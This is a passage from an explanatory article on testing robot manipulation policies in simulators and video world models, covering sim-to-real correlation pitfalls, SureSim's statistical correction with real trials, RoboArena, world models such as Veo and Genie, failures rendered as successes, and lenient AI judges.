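The team also checked whether policies failed for the same reasons in simulation and on the real robot. On the robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout, wording and appearance. REALM produced the same order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt most and unfamiliar objects mattered much less, which could lead a developer to work on the wrong weakness. Gervet and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in navigation.

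To test whether small mismatches between simulated and real objects explain the differences between simulators, the team replaced the banana in one REALM task with a corn cob, a zucchini, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber. The success rates changed, but the order of the policies stayed the same. This suggests that copying each object exactly matters less than the simulator's general quality, though the test covered only one task.

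A little extra training in the simulator also raised REALM's average correlation from 0.785 to 0.878 and halved its MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training. The team suspects that the policies had begun to memorize the simulated tasks and stopped reacting to changes such as new wording.

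The improved figure of 0.878 is probably too optimistic for new tasks. The demonstrations came from the tasks in the test, and the team identified ten as the best number of demonstrations by comparing the results with the same robot trials, so the simulator was effectively tuned to the results it was meant to predict. PolaRiS is more convincing on this point because its training scenes were separate from its test scenes. The strongest check would be to fix every setting first and then try new scenes and new policies.

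### Why a high correlation can be easy to get

The range of policies tested can affect the correlation and MMRV as much as the simulator does. If the team in the worked example adds two policies that never succeed in simulation or in reality, the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.96 and MMRV improves from 0.10 to 0.07, even though the simulator is no better and still ranks the wrong policy first. If the team instead drops policy D, the weakest of the original four, the correlation falls to 0.62.

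Comparisons of simulated and real scores often include policies of widely varying quality. Zhang and colleagues tested each type of policy at several stages of training, and early versions are usually much worse than finished ones. This is a sensible test for someone deciding when to stop training, but it is less informative for someone choosing between two finished policies of similar quality, which are harder to rank in simulation.

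In SimFoundry's robot trials, π0.5 was the best policy or tied for best on all seven tasks. Always guessing π0.5 would therefore have identified a best policy for each task without a simulation. A useful simulator should do better than that guess, for example by finding the tasks on which the policy that usually wins would lose.

A high correlation is also easier to get by luck when only a few policies are tested. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and both followed bell curves, three policies would produce a correlation of at least 0.9 about one time in seven. The chance falls to one in 20 with four policies and about one in 50 with five. Three of SimFoundry's seven tasks had only three policies. The correlation for any single task is therefore weak evidence, though high correlations on all seven would be very unlikely by luck.

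The trash task is an extreme case. The three policies succeeded 20%, 48% and 0% of the time on the robot, and 0%, 4% and 0% in SimFoundry. The correlation is 0.91, but the 4% is a single success in 25 attempts. If that success had gone to the first policy instead, the correlation would have been about −0.10. MMRV is also lenient towards ties, since it penalizes only one of the two tied policies.

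A scatter plot of every policy's two scores would reveal most of these problems, as would confidence intervals for the correlations. *A Practical Recipe* also reports the Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the policies. It says the Pearson correlation can be unstable when the policies are similarly good in reality. Developers most need help in that situation, so an evaluator should also test the simulator on a group of similarly good policies.

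### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

A developer who wants to know one policy's real success rate doesn't have to trust the simulator completely or ignore it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a small number of real trials to correct a large number of simulated ones. Their method, SureSim, borrows a statistical technique called prediction-powered inference, which researchers have used to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. It works like this:

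1. Draw a large random sample of test cases, such as objects to pick up, and run the policy on all of them in simulation.
2. Choose some of these cases at random and run them on the robot too.
3. Calculate the average difference between the real and simulated scores in the paired cases.
4. Add this difference to the average simulated score over all the cases.

Suppose the robot scores 60% on 60 objects and the simulator gives 45% for the same objects, so the simulator is 15 points too low. If the simulator's average over these 60 and another 700 objects is 42%, adding 15 points gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

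The simulator can be very wrong on average without spoiling the estimate, as long as its error is about the same from case to case. The amount of variation in the error is:

Var(R − S) = Var(R) + Var(S) − 2 · r · SD(R) · SD(S)

SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The simulation can help only if the variance above is smaller than Var(R), the variance of the real scores alone. If real and simulated scores are equally spread out, their correlation must be greater than 0.5. This correlation is measured across test cases for a single policy, unlike the one in the table above. A simulator could rank policies perfectly and still fail to predict which objects a given policy will drop.

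Badithela and colleagues first tested a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate, using about 120 objects, mostly toy food. Each object's real score was an average over five starting positions. Across 60 objects with both real and simulated scores, the correlation was 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 18.7 points to 16. The team estimated that using simulation reduced the number of robot trials needed for an interval this narrow by more than 25%.

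For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was just over 20%. After about 500 extra simulations, adding more made hardly any difference, because most of the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. Simulated trials take very few resources, but they can't replace the real trials that measure the simulator's error.

The team then repeated the π0 test without one of its four starting positions, which had been difficult in both simulation and reality. The correlation fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and the saving disappeared. Most of the earlier agreement had come from the contrast between one hard position and three easier ones. Among the easier positions, the simulator couldn't predict which attempts would go well. Adding hopeless policies to a comparison has the same effect, but here the test cases caused it.

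A saving of 20% to 25% is modest compared with the hope that simulation will make most robot trials unnecessary. But the resulting interval accounts for the simulator's faults, because it stays wide if the simulator is poor. A developer who reports an uncorrected simulated score has no protection against those faults.

### RoboArena and the cost of real trials

The alternative is to do all the testing on real robots and share the work. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) does this with evaluators at seven universities, who all use DROID robots and choose their own tasks and surroundings. An evaluator runs two policies on the same task without knowing which is which, then scores them and says which did better. *RoboArena* combines many of these comparisons into an overall ranking.

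Testing policies on real robots, with tasks the evaluators choose, removes the reality gap and leaves developers no fixed set of scenes to tune a policy to. The tests also include cloth, soft objects and awkward contacts, which simulators still handle badly. But the ranking depends on what a few robotics laboratories tend to test, and it covers only policies that can control a DROID robot.

The first study collected over 600 pairwise evaluations of seven policies, or about 29 for each of the 21 possible pairs if spread evenly. That is enough to separate good policies from bad ones, but detecting small improvements takes far more. A team would need about 1,250 attempts with each policy to distinguish a 75% success rate from a 70% one by the usual statistical standards. At three minutes per attempt, that is 125 hours of robot time, with someone putting the objects back after every attempt.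 Testing the next version of the policy would require repeating half of that work.

Jain and colleagues compared PolaRiS with RoboArena and found a correlation of 0.98 between the policies' average scores. They compared only a few policies, which varied widely in quality, so the figure has the weaknesses described above. It is still encouraging, because RoboArena's evaluators chose their tasks without regard to what PolaRiS could simulate. Jain and colleagues recommend PolaRiS for quick, cheap estimates during development and say that it doesn't entirely replace tests on robots.

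## Test worlds generated by video models

PolaRiS and similar systems rebuild a scene's appearance from video, but a physics engine still has to work out what happens when the robot touches something. A learned world model, trained on recordings of robots or other video, replaces the engine as well by predicting the next camera frame. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, write the prediction as:

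ôₜ = f(oₜ₋ₙ, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here each o is a recent camera frame, each a is the action taken at that moment, n is the number of past frames the model uses, and ô is the predicted frame. A test then runs as a closed loop:

1. The evaluator supplies a first frame, usually a photograph of a real scene.
2. The policy receives the frame and chooses an action.
3. The world model generates the next frame from the recent frames and actions.
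4. The policy receives the generated frame as if it came from a camera, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until time runs out.

After a few steps, the model works from its own output, so a small error in one frame can cause a larger one in the next. Wang and colleagues added slight noise to the earlier frames during training so that the model would tolerate imperfect ones. Their model ran stably for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card.

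### Pictures without a state

Unlike Gymnasium's version of the loop, the equation above has no state and produces a new picture directly from old ones. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish renderers, which output pixels, from simulators, which output state, such as the position and velocity of every object. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li co-founded, counts its own real-time video model as a renderer. It gives the example of a generated drone shot in which the buildings look flawless from above but fall apart if someone tries to drive through the city.

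The evaluator needs the state to score the test, although the policy never sees it and could do just as well with a good enough renderer. A generated kitchen has no record of where the cup is, so a person or another AI model has to watch the video to find out. The state also preserves the cup while it is inside a closed cabinet. A model that discards old frames, as Wang and colleagues' does, may have no record that the cup was ever there.

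With a video model, nobody has to model shapes, friction or contact by hand. Wang and colleagues generated worlds with ropes and piles of small pieces, which are hard for physics engines to simulate. For each task, one person spent around six hours recording about 600 episodes of a robot playing with the objects. New scenes can take even less work, because an evaluator can edit the first photograph and have the model generate the video from there.

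### Three comparisons with real robots

Wang and colleagues ran four types of policy in their generated worlds and on a real robot. The policies had to push a T-shaped block, thread a rope through clips, put a mug on a plate and sweep up a pile. Each policy started from the same 20 configurations per task in both settings. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three. The comparison included half-trained versions of the policies, which makes a high correlation easier to get. All the starting configurations also came from the range the world model had trained on.

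*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a simulator made by further training Veo 2, a general video generator, to follow a robot's planned movements. The team used it to test eight versions of a policy on five two-armed tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each 8-second generated episode succeeded. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

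The team then used an image editor to change the starting scenes, and recreated the changes with real objects. For the strongest policy, the simulator predicted that adding soft toys to the table would reduce performance least, adding a coloured cloth would reduce it more, and having to pick up an unfamiliar object would reduce it most. Results from the real trials largely matched these predictions, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

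Edited scenes also let the team test situations that would be dangerous to set up. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it didn't remove a pair of scissors first. The real robot repeated both mistakes in tests with props. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the simulator fails to predict a real hazard or predicts a false one.

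*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also automated the scoring. It ran eight policies from RoboArena, the shared ranking of policies on real robots, in a world model that started from RoboArena's opening camera images. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, scored the videos, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with RoboArena's real ones. The 4,186 episodes lasted 30 seconds each, or about 35 hours of robot time, and took about 100 hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. Telling a 75% success rate from a 70% one takes 1,250 attempts per policy, which at that rate would need about 60 hours on one processor for two policies. More attempts would reduce random error but not any bias in the world model.

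Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an underwater station. The resulting scores still correlated with RoboArena's at 0.970. But RoboArena's robots had worked in ordinary surroundings, so the result shows only that new scenery barely changed the simulated ranking. A world model that left out the difficulties of working in a mine would produce the same result.

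### Genie 3 and its successor

Genie 3, a Google DeepMind world model from 2025, can generate a world from a text prompt alone. According to the abstract for *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the model produces 24 frames per second and keeps the world consistent for minutes. Users can also change the world while it is running by typing a prompt. An evaluator could use this to test adaptation, for instance by making a door jam halfway through a task.

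DeepMind presented Genie 3 partly as a way to evaluate agents, but The Decoder reported at the model's launch that agents had a restricted set of actions and interactions lasted only a few minutes. Simulations with several agents weren't yet reliable, and readable text appeared only if the prompt included it. SIMA 2 could walk to landmarks in Genie 3's worlds, but these limits would make BEHAVIOR's long, two-handed chores much harder to run there.

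In October, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced a successor with sound and what they call advanced physics (*Genie 4*, 2026). It opened in November to subscribers of Google's most expensive AI plan (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Better physics would make it more useful for testing, but only comparisons with real trials can show whether its scores are accurate.

### Failures that turn into successes

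Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them may learn that a cup is usually lifted when a gripper is near it, whatever the gripper does. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *MiraBench* by altering successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early. Of the 12 model configurations they tested, the six that took raw robot commands showed the failure in 12.8% to 48.7% of cases.

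More training on successful demonstrations can make a video model even more likely to show a robot succeeding when its actions should have led to failure. In one model, this training raised the share of ordinary tasks shown as completed from 14% to 92%, but the share of failures shown correctly fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

Suppose a world model shows a fraction h of real failures as successes. A policy with a real success rate of R then gets a simulated score of:

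S = R + h(1 − R)

If h, the share of failures scored as successes, is 0.5, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores 90%, and one that succeeds 40% of the time scores 70%. The policies are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. *GroundedDream* (2026) found this pattern when it compared two world models with a conventional simulator. Both world models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies.

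The ranking can also change if h differs between policies. A policy that succeeds 60% of the time would score 64% if it fails by reaching for the wrong object and the model depicts 90% of those failures correctly. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time would score 80% if it fails by letting the object slip and the model turns 60% of those failures into successes.

Adding failures to a video model's training data makes it less likely to predict success for actions that fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, altered successful demonstrations and executed the altered versions to find out which ones failed. A model trained on the standard data rated 80% of 484 such failures as likely successes. Four versions also trained on executed failures did so for 30% to 43%. On a physical arm, the share of failures that the model predicted would look like successes fell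 from 90% to 33%.

A model can also reduce these errors by predicting failure more often. On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues' retrained model rated only 2.5% of failures as successes, but it also rated 99.4% of successes as failures. *DreamTrue* (2026) checks policy scores more directly. Its training method, which also uses altered actions, cut the average error in predicted success rates from 12.9 percentage points to 7.1, although the reference rates came from a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

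### Outside the training data

A policy under test chooses its own actions, so it can push an object in a way that no training recording covers. The video model still generates a frame and the policy reacts to it, so the simulation can drift away from anything a real robot would encounter. Weak policies are the most likely to cause this drift because they stray furthest from the demonstrations.

Longer tasks are harder to test this way. If a world model has a 1% chance per second of an error that spoils the test, 92% of 8-second episodes will have no such error, but only 74% of 30-second episodes and 3% of six-minute ones will. The Gemini Robotics Team lists longer episodes as an unsolved problem, along with contact between the robot and small objects. In one of its videos, a new object appears while the gripper is handling another. Jeon and colleagues found that their scenes were usually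 stable until the robot touched an object, which might then disintegrate or change shape.

Conventional simulators have faults of this kind too. Habitat let robots slide along walls, but Kadian and colleagues could find the cause and switch the sliding off. To fix a similar fault in a learned world model, developers have to collect recordings of the missing behaviour and retrain the model, without knowing in advance which other behaviours are missing.

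### AI judges

Jeon and colleagues designed their scoring to allow for the world model's faults. GPT-4o scored each episode from 0 to 5. Success earned 5, and a robot that reached the right object just as the generated video broke down still earned 3. This is fairer to the policy than counting the episode as a failure, but it gives credit for a grasp that might not have worked. When the team counted only complete successes, the correlation with RoboArena fell from 0.989 to 0.901.

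The judge was also lenient. In a check of about 100 episodes, its scores averaged about one point higher than people's, and it sometimes reported success when nothing in the scene had moved. If it were equally lenient with every policy, the ranking wouldn't change. Replacing it with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correlation of 0.944, so the result doesn't depend on one judge. But two judges can share a weakness, and *RoboProbe* (2026) notes that such models still have limited ability to judge precise geometry and how a scene changes over time. A cup resting on the edge of a plate is hard to judge for both reasons. An optimistic world model and a lenient judge would also both raise the score.

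Agreement between an AI judge and human raters is weaker evidence of the judge's accuracy if the raters see only what the judge sees. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.5's scores with human scores on 800 generated videos and found a correlation of 0.86. GPT-5.5 and the human raters saw the same ten frames from each video, so the comparison can't reveal errors that happen between frames.

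### How accurate the physics is

*WorldExam* tests whether a generated world reacts to what happens in it. A prompt might tell a person to walk forward without mentioning the box in the way, and the score depends on what happens to the box. The benchmark has 1,474 cases and covers 20 video models, though none from the Genie series. Some models take keyboard-like actions, while others take written instructions. These are the best scores out of 100 for each type:

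| Test | Models driven by actions | Models driven by text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character moves as instructed | 55.5 | 37.3 |
| Character adapts to stairs and slopes | 27.5 | 64.4 |
| Objects react to contact | 33.8 | 76.0 |
| Other people or animals react | 60.4 | 85.1 |
| Physical processes unfold correctly | 33.4 | 63.8 |

An evaluator needs a model driven by actions, because a policy produces actions. In these tests, action-driven models followed instructions better, but their worlds often failed to respond, with characters walking straight through objects. Only two such models could be tested, so the results may not hold for others.

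Visual quality was no guide to task performance. The average visual scores of the seven text-driven models all lay between 79.6 and 81.0, while their average task scores ranged from 39.9 to 65.0. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) measures quantities in the videos rather than relying on general impressions. It set eight video models 40 tasks in areas such as mechanics, optics and fluids, and the best model scored 57.8 out of 100. *WMEval* (2026) instead runs the same actions in a world model and in a Unity simulation, where the true state is available for comparison.

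These scores are hard to reconcile with RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989, unless ranking policies requires less physics than it appears to. Many differences between policies may show before the robot touches anything. In one of Jeon and colleagues' examples, a weak policy went for the wrong object both in the generated world and on the real robot. In the Veo-based tests, many failures with unfamiliar objects came from the robot heading for a familiar one instead. A world model can depict that mistake without simulating any contact correctly. It would be much less reliable for comparing two policies that both reach for the right cup and differ only in how well they hold it.
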